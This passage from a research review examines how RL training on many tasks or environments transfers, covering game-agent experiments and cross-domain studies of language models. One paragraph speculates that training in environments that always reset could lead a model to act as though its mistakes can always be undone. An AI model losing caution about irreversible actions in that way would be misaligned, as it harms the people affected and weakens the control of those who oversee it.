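None of these results gives the number of training environments a developer needs. A toy model can at least show what that number depends on. It is an illustration, and its inputs are not estimates of anything. Suppose there are *D* equally important types of task and the model starts with the same gap, set to 1, between its performance and the desired level on each. Training on one type closes that type's gap completely. It also closes a share *t* of whatever gap remains on every other type. After training on *n* types, a fraction 1 − *n*/*D* of the types remain untrained, and each of those has a gap of (1 − *t*)^*n*, so

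average gap = (1 − *n*/*D*) × (1 − *t*)^*n*

The table shows how many types a developer must train on to close 90% of the gap.

| Transfer *t* | Types needed, *D* = 1,000 | Types needed, *D* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 18,000 |
| 0.001 | 782 | 2,186 |
| 0.01 | 207 | 228 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 45 |

The number of types of work in the economy, *D*, matters only when transfer is small. Going from 1,000 types to 20,000 raises the number needed in training by 17,100 with no transfer, by 21 at *t* = 0.01, and by none at *t* = 0.05. When *D* is large, the number needed is about 2.3 ÷ *t*, whatever *D* is.

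Transfer starts to substantially reduce the number of training types needed when *t* is around 1/*D*, where training on one type helps all the other types combined about as much as it helps the type itself. With 20,000 types, a transfer of 0.001 is 20 times that level, so even this small share cuts the requirement from 18,000 types to 2,186.

Shares this small are hard to measure. With a gap of 50 percentage points on a benchmark, training on one type would raise the score on another by 0.5 points if *t* is 0.01 and by 0.05 points if *t* is 0.001. The sampling error on a benchmark of 500 tasks is about 2 points, so an experiment that trains on one type and tests on another can't distinguish these values. Yet in the larger economy, a *t* of 0.001 implies nearly ten times as many training types as a *t* of 0.01. Training on 50 types and testing on types left out would distinguish the two values,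 because the gains would be about 2.4 points if *t* is 0.001 and 20 points if *t* is 0.01.

### Where the toy model fails

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that some training environments preserved performance elsewhere better than others, and that agents trained on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, did well even in the far more realistic SciWorld. The paper calls its evidence indicative because it compared few domains.

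Transfer is probably also clustered, with much of it between two programming languages and little between programming and nursing. Suppose the 1,000 types form 50 clusters of 20, and training on one type closes half the remaining gap on the others in its cluster and none of the gap outside it. The average *t* is then just under 0.01, for which the simple formula gives 216 types. A developer who spreads training evenly over all 50 clusters needs 156, but one who trains on every type in ten clusters uses 200 and closes 20% of the gap. With transfer like this, the number of clusters that training reaches matters more than the average *t*, much as the number of features covered matters in the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

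Transfer can be negative, meaning that training on one type of task makes the model worse at another or slower to learn the next. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that a small amount of diversity helped agents learn a series of new kinds of task, while a large amount made this harder. In the toy model, *t* stays the same however many types came before. If *t* fell as *n* rose, the later rows of the table would be too optimistic.

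Under the formula, transfer also eventually closes the whole gap, which is doubtful. Suppose 30% of each type's gap is specific to that type, such as the rules of one country's tax code, and training on other types can't close it. Then even at *t* = 0.05, a developer needs to train on 667 of 1,000 types, or 13,334 of 20,000, to close 90% of the average gap. In the 1,000-type economy, the first 45 types close about 65% of the gap, and the next 622 close another 25 points. Some of the type-specific part consists of facts that a user can put in the prompt, which was Nair's point about missing information, so a developer doesn't need an environment to teach them.

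## Experiments with game-playing agents on generated levels

Video games are the easiest place to measure how performance on new tasks rises with the number of training tasks, because a program can make the tasks. In procedural generation, the program turns a starting number, called a seed, into a complete level with its own layout and obstacles. Each seed gives a different level, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term zero-shot generalisation for doing well in unseen situations without further training. An agent that instead learns the peculiarities of its training environments is overfitting.

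### One game, many levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built a simple game called CoinRun for such tests in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level in every round. Each agent practised for 256 million steps. They ran the experiment with both a small neural network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repeats.

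| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

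The agents trained on 100 levels had the best training scores but failed on a third of new levels. The agent with unlimited levels met about two million of them in its 256 million steps, almost never the same one twice. If the other agents' rounds lasted about as long, an agent with 100 levels played each one some 20,000 times. With total practice held fixed, each increase in the number of training levels raised the score on unseen levels.

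A deeper network needed far fewer training levels to generalize. The small network solved 90% of unseen levels only when it had unlimited training levels, whereas the deeper one did so with 2,000. An even larger network did better still, though Cobbe and colleagues noticed diminishing returns beyond that size.

They also tested regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising, on agents trained on 500 levels. Penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network and covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles all improved performance on unseen levels. Combining several of these methods worked only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests they fix much the same problem. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped most.

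The number of training levels an agent needs to do about as well on new levels varies a lot between games, even simple ones. In a maze game, the agent solved 99.2% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap fell below two points only at 64,000 mazes. In CoinRun, the deeper network needed 4,000 levels to get the gap that low. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over platforms, the agent scored about as well on new levels as on old ones by 6,400 levels (11.4 points against 11.7), but both scores kept rising as levels were added, to about 15 points at 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that the hard ones need. So a developer who stops adding tasks once the gap between training and test scores closes may stop too early.

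In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen. For each game, they trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Larger networks again learned faster and generalised better.

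Agents then played levels in a fixed order, as in an Atari game, with each round starting at the first level and ending at a failure. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on levels in random order showed they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This casts doubt on years of high Atari scores as evidence of general skill, since those agents also met nearly the same situations repeatedly.

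Procgen tests agents on new levels of the games they trained on, but not on new games. A 2020 competition added four unpublished games, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), but used them to evaluate the entrants' training methods, not agents that had already been trained. A method that works on every new game may still have to train an agent from scratch on each one. If the same were true of language models, a laboratory's training recipe would work in any environment, but someone would still have to build an environment for each new task.

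### Many games in one world

DeepMind's XLand varies the game as well as the level. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines each task as a combination of a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is a walled 3D arena of floors and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal, which is a logical formula made of simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". Hide and seek needs only one relation per player, since the seeker earns reward while it sees the hider and the hider earns reward while the seeker doesn't see it. A goal can combine up to nine of about 200 relations, which gives more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games. A small arena of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

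According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks over 200 billion steps. Those 700,000 games are less than one in 10³¹ of the possible games, though many possible games differ only in details such as an object's colour.

Most randomly generated tasks were too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from, so the training program filtered them. It played each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with random actions. It kept the task only if the agent seldom did very well, the agent reliably beat random play, and random play did badly. In one experiment, removing this filter cut the agent's score by about 65%.

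The test set had 11,746 tasks, with games and worlds not used in training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for people. A single moment of reward in a two-minute round counts, so this is a low bar. The median score was 112% of a reference level set by other trained agents, so it doesn't show that the agent plays better than people.

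A further 42 handmade tasks are more informative. Without further training, the agent could play hide and seek, king of the hill and a version of capture the flag. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with its gadget and walked up. DeepMind concedes that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it happens consistently. The agent had also trained on games in which it had to see the other player while that player pursued a different goal, so hide and seek recombined familiar elements.

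The agent failed where a task needed something that training had left out:

- It fell into a chasm and stayed there. No training world had a pit without an exit, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent had come to assume it couldn't be trapped.
- It could build one ramp but not the several that some tasks required.
- It couldn't lead another player, who was programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor. Succeeding would have required experimenting with the other player's behaviour, which it didn't do.

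The general agent learned an easy version of the leading task after half an hour of extra training. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, an agent trained from scratch for the same half-hour earned at least 9% of the best possible score and failed completely on most tasks. The general agent earned at least 39% without extra training and 77% with the extra half-hour. Even where its skills didn't transfer directly, broad training let the agent learn the missing skill much faster.

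All of XLand's tasks share the same controls and physics, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms it adds far more tasks than environments. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team also varied the rules between tasks. In one task, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear when they come near each other, and a purple cube appear. All or part of a rule can be hidden, so the agent has to discover it by trying things. The agent gets several trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

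As in Ghosh's argument, exploring helps when hidden rules differ from task to task. The resulting Adaptive Agent solved unseen hand-made tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without any change to its weights. A plain recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into one running summary, couldn't adapt at all in this setting, but networks that could look back at particular past moments did. Adaptation also depended on the size and complexity of the set of training tasks. These results are the best evidence from games that training on many environments can teach an agent how to handle a new one, although the agent's body, its controls and the language used to state goals stayed the same throughout.

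### From one Atari game to another

Atari games share a screen and a joystick but have different rules and graphics, because they weren't designed as variations on one another. Transfer between them has been weak and sometimes negative. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) pretrained a network on several games, then continued training it on a new one. Pretraining saved up to 5 million frames of training, or about four days of computing at the time, in each of Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball. It gave little or no lasting help in Krull, Road Runner and Gopher, and it seemed to slow learning in Robotank, the only game in the set with a first-person 3D view.

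Pretraining on similar-looking games didn't reliably help either. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorted games into five groups with similar pictures and themes, then compared pretraining on a whole group with pretraining only on the game under test. Using the whole group modestly improved performance on one game, Kangaroo, but made no difference on a few others and hurt performance on most. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), visual features learned from several Atari games gave worse results on most games than features learned from the test game alone, though still much better results than random features.

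Two later studies got better results. The model in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) trained on recordings of 41 games, then on 1% of the recordings for each of five other games. It beat a standard method that learned from the same 1% with no pretraining. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) found large gains on one game after pretraining on four others with a similar structure. Most of the benefit came from a component that learns to infer the player's actions from changes on the screen.

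The studies may disagree partly because they tried to transfer different things. The two with the poorest results transferred visual features. In the 41-game study, methods that learned only such features also did worse than the model that learned to choose actions. But both positive studies gave the model recordings from the new game before testing it, so neither shows an agent playing a game it has never seen, as XLand's agent did.

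XLand's games are built from the same parts, unlike Atari's, and its agents trained on hundreds of thousands of games, while Atari agents trained on a few dozen at most. None of these experiments separates the effect of the games' similarity from the effect of their number. Training an agent on thousands of games as different from one another as Breakout and Robotank, then testing it on new ones, would directly test Amodei's view that variety itself produces generalisation.

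### More copies are not more environments

Training programs usually run many copies of a game at once to collect experience faster, and researchers call these copies "parallel environments". The number of copies is separate from the number of levels. In the CoinRun experiments, each agent trained in 256 copies at a time, whether it had 100 levels or an unlimited supply.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, explain how extra copies can keep learning from stalling. PPO, the algorithm that also trained the CoinRun and Procgen agents, alternates between collecting attempts from all the copies and updating the agent on them. With few copies, the attempts give a noisy estimate of what would improve the agent. If each update also changes the agent a lot, it keeps jumping around a good solution without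 settling on it, and its score stalls. They demonstrated this on simulated robots with 512 different bodies. A stalled agent started improving again as soon as they limited how far each update could move it from its earlier behaviour.

Running more copies of the game in parallel makes each batch less noisy and, in the training recipe used here, also makes each update more conservative. In Kinetix, a game with simulated 2D physics, an agent trained with standard settings stopped improving after fewer than 10 billion steps. With more than a million copies, the agent kept improving up to a trillion steps.

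Training on a million parallel copies of the same 100 CoinRun levels would give the agent a very precise estimate of how to improve on those levels, but that precision is no reason to expect more success on a 101st. In practice, adding copies can also add levels, since an open-ended game like Kinetix can put a different level in every copy. The same distinction applies to training language models. Raising DeepSeek's 16 rollouts per question to 64 would give a cleaner signal about the same question but would not add tasks, as new questions would. Running more copies takes only computing power, but people have to spend time designing new kinds of environment, so a company could report a huge number of parallel environments without training on a wider range of tasks.

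### What carries over to language models

The CoinRun agents started with random weights, so they had to learn what a wall, a coin and a jump look like from the screen and an occasional reward. A language model already knows what an inbox is for when it starts RL, so the figures of 4,000 or 10,000 levels can't be used to estimate how many office tasks it needs. It probably needs fewer, since the deeper network needed far fewer levels than the small one, and XLand's broadly trained agent learned new tasks that an untrained agent couldn't learn in the same time.

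Transfer may also be harder for language models than for these agents. CoinRun and Procgen drew their test levels from the same generator as the training levels, and agents still needed thousands of training levels to generalize to them. Developers want language models to transfer between much less similar tasks, such as from code to contract law, and results on new levels of a familiar game don't show that they will.

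Pretraining would probably prevent some of XLand's failures. A language model's pretraining text describes people falling into holes, so the model wouldn't need a training level with a chasm to learn the danger. But that text can't describe a particular company's private approval system. RL may also remove caution that the model already had, as in the invented mail example. If every practice environment resets after each attempt, a model may learn to act as though mistakes can always be undone, much as XLand's agent acted as though every pit had an exit. The game experiments make this loss of caution plausible but don't test it, because their agents had no prior knowledge to lose.

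The need for held-out tests is the finding that applies most clearly to language models, since a large model could also memorise a few hundred practice tasks. Developers now routinely use separate test sets for language models and have started writing programs that generate whole environments for them.

Since Kirk and colleagues' 2021 survey, the Adaptive Agent has learned the rules of new tasks from experience during the test, and Beukman and colleagues have shown how to keep such agents improving for far longer. But research on these agents has largely separated from research on language models. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 papers on RL environments and found two distinct groups, one centred on language models and the knowledge they bring, and the other on generalisation within particular domains. Their analysis tracks publications,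 so it can't show which kind of agent transfers better.

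## Experiments that train a language model in one domain and test it in others

Researchers can directly test whether training a language model in mathematics also makes it better at law, which game experiments can't show. They copy one model several times, train each copy with RL in a different domain under the same settings, and test every copy and the original model in every domain. If the mathematics copy beats the original at law by more than chance would explain, the gain must come from the mathematics training.

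Comparing finished models takes less work than training new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. A developer who releases a reasoning model has often mixed several domains in its RL, trained it to imitate worked solutions, and chosen its own algorithm and length of training. A gain on law could come from any of these. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, made both kinds of comparison on the same 16 benchmarks, and the results don't fully agree.

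### Eighteen finished models

For the first comparison, they started from 466 models on Hugging Face, confirmed that 31 had been trained with RL, and kept 12 that had public training data and a suitable size. They then added other sizes of those models and one hand-picked model, for a total of 18 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each model with its base model in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers law, finance, medicine and checking claims against tables.

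On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere, but individual results varied widely. Eight models got worse in their own training domain, and six got better outside it. Five models' scores changed by more than 20 points either inside or outside their training domain. The other 13 gained an average of 1.5 points in their training domains and roughly zero elsewhere.

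Some of the extreme results probably reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in code, but its base model had scored only 0.5% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where a 3-billion-parameter base model from the same family scored 67.3%. The larger model is unlikely to have known less Python, so it probably wrote answers that the grader couldn't read, and RL fixed that. Training on mathematics and code seems to have had the opposite effect on a model whose score on TabFact fell from 64.2% to 7.1%. TabFact asks whether a claim about a table is true or false, so guessing would get about half the answers right.

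Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of problems, so the averages also depend heavily on one or two large benchmarks. The same 7-billion-parameter coding model improved on six of the nine benchmarks outside code, by as much as 69 points, yet its average score on the nine fell by 23.3 points. The only large fall was on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 61.7% to 17.5%. LegalBench must therefore contain most of the problems in that average.

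With these cautions, results from the finished models suggest that training on mathematics improves performance on code, and vice versa. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points on mathematics and 4.8 on code, while those trained only on code gained 9.5 on code and 15.4 on mathematics. The gains from code-only training are probably inflated, because they include the coding models with implausibly low starting scores. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge benchmarks.

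The models trained on knowledge tasks gained 21.4 points on mathematics and 12.2 on code, but I would not rely heavily on those figures.

Of the four models trained on finance, chat or instruction-following, only Nvidia's Nemotron Nano gained more than 4 points on either of the two contest benchmarks. It rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on the 2024 AIME. Practice at following instructions is unlikely to explain so large a gain, which probably came from other training between the two versions.

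Some benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. One 14-billion-parameter model trained on code started from a base model that already scored 95% on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and on the AMC mathematics contest, so any transfer from code to mathematics could have raised those scores only slightly.

### One model, three kinds of practice

The controlled experiment removes most of these problems. It used three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. One copy trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems, and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects, excluding those that tested only fact recall. Each copy went through its problems once, with the same algorithm (GRPO), settings and pass-or-fail scoring. The table gives the starting model's score on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, then the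 change in points after each kind of training.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.7 | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 (contest problems) | 84.2 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest) | 27.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 47.4 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
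| BigCodeBench (programs using many functions) | 11.2 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 17.5 | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 66.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

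Training on mathematics slightly raised scores on six of the seven coding benchmarks. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Hu and colleagues ran it once, so the 3.7-point gain there amounts to six more problems solved. Training on code did little for mathematics and lowered the arithmetic score. The controlled runs therefore support transfer only from mathematics to code, although results from the finished models had suggested transfer in both directions.

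None of the practice moved the law score by more than half a point, and all of it lowered the finance score. If Ross Taylor is right that checkable problems teach a model general habits such as checking its work, there should have been at least some gain here. But this model had already imitated R1's reasoning, so it may have picked up those habits before the experiment. A model that had never seen such reasoning would be a fairer test.

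The copy trained on knowledge questions raised its average training reward by 71%, against 10% for the mathematics copy and 22% for the code copy. Yet it did worse than the starting model on the knowledge benchmarks taken together, while its mathematics results improved by a statistically significant amount. *Breaking Barriers* explains the mathematics gain by proposing that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills of structured reasoning. The AIME results suggest a simpler explanation. Knowledge training raised that score by 4.4 points and mathematics training by 4.0, so the gain there may not depend on what the model practised.

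The failure within the knowledge domain also shows that "domain" is a loose term. Training questions from many subjects and a test on financial documents both count as knowledge, but they may require few of the same skills. To measure how alike the domains are, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and had GPT-4o label each step of Claude's reasoning as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains, with 0 meaning no difference. Mathematics and code differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge by 0.29, and code and knowledge by 0.69. That ordering fits the weak transfer from code to law and finance, but it is based on the reasoning of another, much stronger model.

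The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 outside it. It improved on eight of the 12 outside benchmarks, so the loss comes mostly from finance and the weighting. When the researchers repeated the run starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 outside it. They count this as a replication because the gap between the two changes was about 5 points both times. But the decision to build more environments depends on the change outside mathematics, which went from a loss to a gain.

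They also tested the mathematics copy every 100 steps over a longer run. Its gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points to 4.7, while its loss in other domains grew from 0.3 to 1.5. It is plausible that more training in one domain gradually weakens a model in others, but the longer runs scored only about 73% on MATH-500, well below both the starting model (84.2%) and the first mathematics copy (87.1%). This suggests that something besides the amount of training differed between the runs.

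### Easy tests gain and hard tests don't

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used larger models that hadn't imitated anyone's reasoning. They started from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, straight from pretraining, and divided the work into six domains:

- mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text;
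- logic, such as zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns which pet or lives in which house;
- simulation, where the model predicts what a program will output without running it;
- tabular questions, which require reasoning over complicated tables.

For each of the six domains, a separate copy of each model was trained on 3,000 examples, and another copy was trained on all 18,000. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved noticeably whichever domain the model was trained on. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model was trained on them directly, although the 32-billion-parameter model also improved modestly on tables after training in other domains. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which gives a model much more to draw on in mathematics, code and science.

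How well RL appeared to transfer also depended on the difficulty of the tests. Training in other domains helped much more with easier tests, such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, than with AIME or LiveCodeBench. It did almost nothing on the tests where the starting model scored lowest, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

Cheng and colleagues tested each copy every ten steps and reported the version with the best average across all 13 tests, including those outside its training domain. Choosing results this way makes transfer look somewhat better, and could hide the collapse of an outside score that rose early.

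They did see such collapses in another experiment. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either a full range of mathematics problems or a set filtered to keep mostly hard ones. The hard set led to a higher AIME score (21.7% versus 15.8%) but a lower HumanEval score (73.1% versus 82.3%). So the choice of problems within a single domain can change transfer by 9 points, more than most of the differences between domains in Hu's table.

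The copy trained on all 18,000 examples did about as well in each domain as the copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. It saw the same 3,000 examples from each domain, so the other 15,000 did not hurt its performance. When Hu and colleagues split 40,000 problems evenly among their three domains, the copy trained on the mixture lost 3.6 points on mathematics, where it had only a third as much training data, but gained 1.9 on code.

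Cheng and colleagues then trained both models on their whole collection of 92,000 examples and compared them with models of the same size that other groups had trained mostly on mathematics or science. At 32 billion parameters, their model solved 45% of zebra puzzles, while two models trained on mathematics solved about 1%. One of those two did better on AIME, scoring 47.5% against 34.9%. These results show the value of including a domain in training. Two other tests came from outside all six domains, so they better measure transfer. At 7 billion parameters, the broadly trained model scored 35.8% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 18.6% on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. A model trained on science and mathematics questions did slightly better on both, with 39.6% and 19.8%. At 32 billion parameters, the broadly trained model led on LiveBench by 5.5 points and tied on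 IFEval. On unfamiliar tasks, training on six domains therefore didn't reliably beat narrower training.

### Larger models and longer practice on mathematics

If transfer grew with model size, experiments on small models would be a poor guide to what leading laboratories can expect. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each setup three times.

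On logarithmic scales, the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model failed fell in a straight line as computing power increased. Larger models had steeper lines, though this advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. A formula fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress. The models also improved on all four external mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic to AIME.

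In other domains, scores on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, rose only slightly. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, and Tan and colleagues suspect that intensive mathematics training damaged other kinds of reasoning. The puzzle test has only 200 items, but the result fits the finding that logic gains little from training in other domains. It also doesn't suggest that increasing model size alone produces transfer, at least up to 72 billion parameters.

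Tan and colleagues found little transfer to HumanEval, where Cheng and colleagues had found a clear gain. The training data may explain part of the difference. Tan's mathematics problems came from Cheng's filtered collection, which leaves out many easy problems, and training on those harder problems lowered HumanEval scores in Cheng's own comparison. Tan and colleagues also tracked their runs throughout training, whereas Cheng and colleagues picked the best point. Together, the studies suggest that a model's easy gains in other domains come early and may fade if training continues on one subject.

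In the mathematics runs, Tan and colleagues held total practice fixed and varied how often the model repeated each problem. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to performance on held-out problems, and overfitting appeared only at 100. In CoinRun, by contrast, more training levels helped even with total practice held fixed. A language model that already knows a lot of mathematics seems to need practice more than new problems, at least within that domain. Tan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that repetition is equally harmless for transfer to other domains.

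### Practising conversation to get better at mathematics

When they move from one domain to another, all of these experiments change both the questions and the way of grading them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model straight from pretraining, each with 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser. The prompts were contest mathematics problems, questions from the web on many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. For mathematics, a rule checked the final answer. For web questions, a small model compared the answer with a reference. The third grader was a reward model, trained on people's preferences between answers, which scored the whole response without a reference answer.

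The table gives the results in percent. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation by measuring how often another language model judges the model's reply better than a rival's.

| Prompts | Grader | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
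| Web questions | Answer-checking model | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every kind of training raised mathematics and code scores by similar amounts. On both MATH-500 and HumanEval, a model trained only on chat requests graded by human preferences matched one trained on mathematics with checked answers. At first sight, this is far stronger transfer than in Hu's experiment, where mathematics training raised the HumanEval score by 4 points instead of 24.

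The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Hu's had already learned to reason from R1, while Yin's had only finished pretraining and so had more unused ability. An 8-billion-parameter version of Yin's model solved 32.9% of HumanEval before RL, far less than the 4-billion-parameter version, and between 85% and 90% afterwards. The larger model is unlikely to have started out worse at programming, so its score before training seems to have understated its ability, which almost any RL brought out. RL on just 1,000 chat prompts was enough for most of the gain in both mathematics and code.

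Yin and colleagues argue that the gains reflect more than better formatting. On MATH-500, the starting model made reasoning errors on 26.6% of problems and format errors on only 1.8%, and RL cut the reasoning errors to about 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations lowered the MATH-500 score to 46.2%, so further training alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the error analysis doesn't cover HumanEval, where scores rose about three times as much as the 6 to 8 points gained on MATH-500.

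The results for conversation were quite different. Training with checked answers improved it, which supports Amodei's claim that gains on verifiable tasks reach tasks that are hard to verify, but the improvement levelled off early. General-Reasoner-4B, trained with an answer-checking grader on 46 times as many questions from the web, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. With the reward model as grader, the score rose steadily as the prompts became more open-ended, from 34.3% for mathematics to 61.2% for chat. More checkable questions couldn't produce these further gains, much as extra training tasks in the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues can't teach a feature that none of them uses.

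The judge was a model, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model still led on AlpacaEval 2, but its lead shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13. The chat prompts also cover many subjects, and the reward model may have learned something about which answers are correct. Chat is therefore a broader training domain than contest mathematics, which partly explains why its gains transfer widely.

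The order of training mattered too. A copy trained on checked mathematics first and chat second reached 83.2% on MATH-500, the best mathematics score of any 4-billion-parameter run, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%. As in the longer mathematics runs, later training in one domain reduced gains in another, so a developer may have to keep some training in every domain that matters.

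These runs were very short. Each copy produced about 61,000 rollouts, compared with some 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and wrote single answers of at most 3,072 tokens with no tools or extended reasoning. Even the best copies solved only about one AIME problem in seven. At 4 billion parameters, the math-trained model scored slightly higher on AIME than the chat-trained one, but at 8 billion the chat-trained model was ahead, 15.7% to 13.5%. The experiment is good evidence about the first gains from RL, which seem to come from almost any practice, but much weaker evidence about the later gains that a developer would be buying environments to get.

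## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks and environments

To see how performance changes as developers add training tasks or environments, researchers keep the training recipe the same, raise the number in steps, and test every resulting model on tasks that none of them trained on. Comparing a mathematics-trained model with a chat-trained one doesn't show this trend. A few dozen environments may be enough if scores level off early, but developers have a reason to keep building more if scores continue to rise.

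Instruction tuning, in which a model learns by imitating good answers to many kinds of written instruction, gave an early hint that the variety of training tasks matters. Researchers who have since run the same kind of test with RL cite Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, as a case where adding new kinds of task mattered more than adding examples.

### Four hundred kinds of puzzle

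Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 programs by hand, each of which generates an unlimited supply of one kind of problem and checks the answers. One program asks the model to sort a list of numbers. Another makes up a function, differentiates it and asks the model to recover the original, then checks the answer by differentiating it and comparing the two derivatives. Others set Sudoku puzzles, route-finding problems on networks or counting problems adapted from programming contests. The model has to solve every problem in writing, without running code, because the aim is to practise reasoning, even on tasks such as sorting where code would be more reliable.

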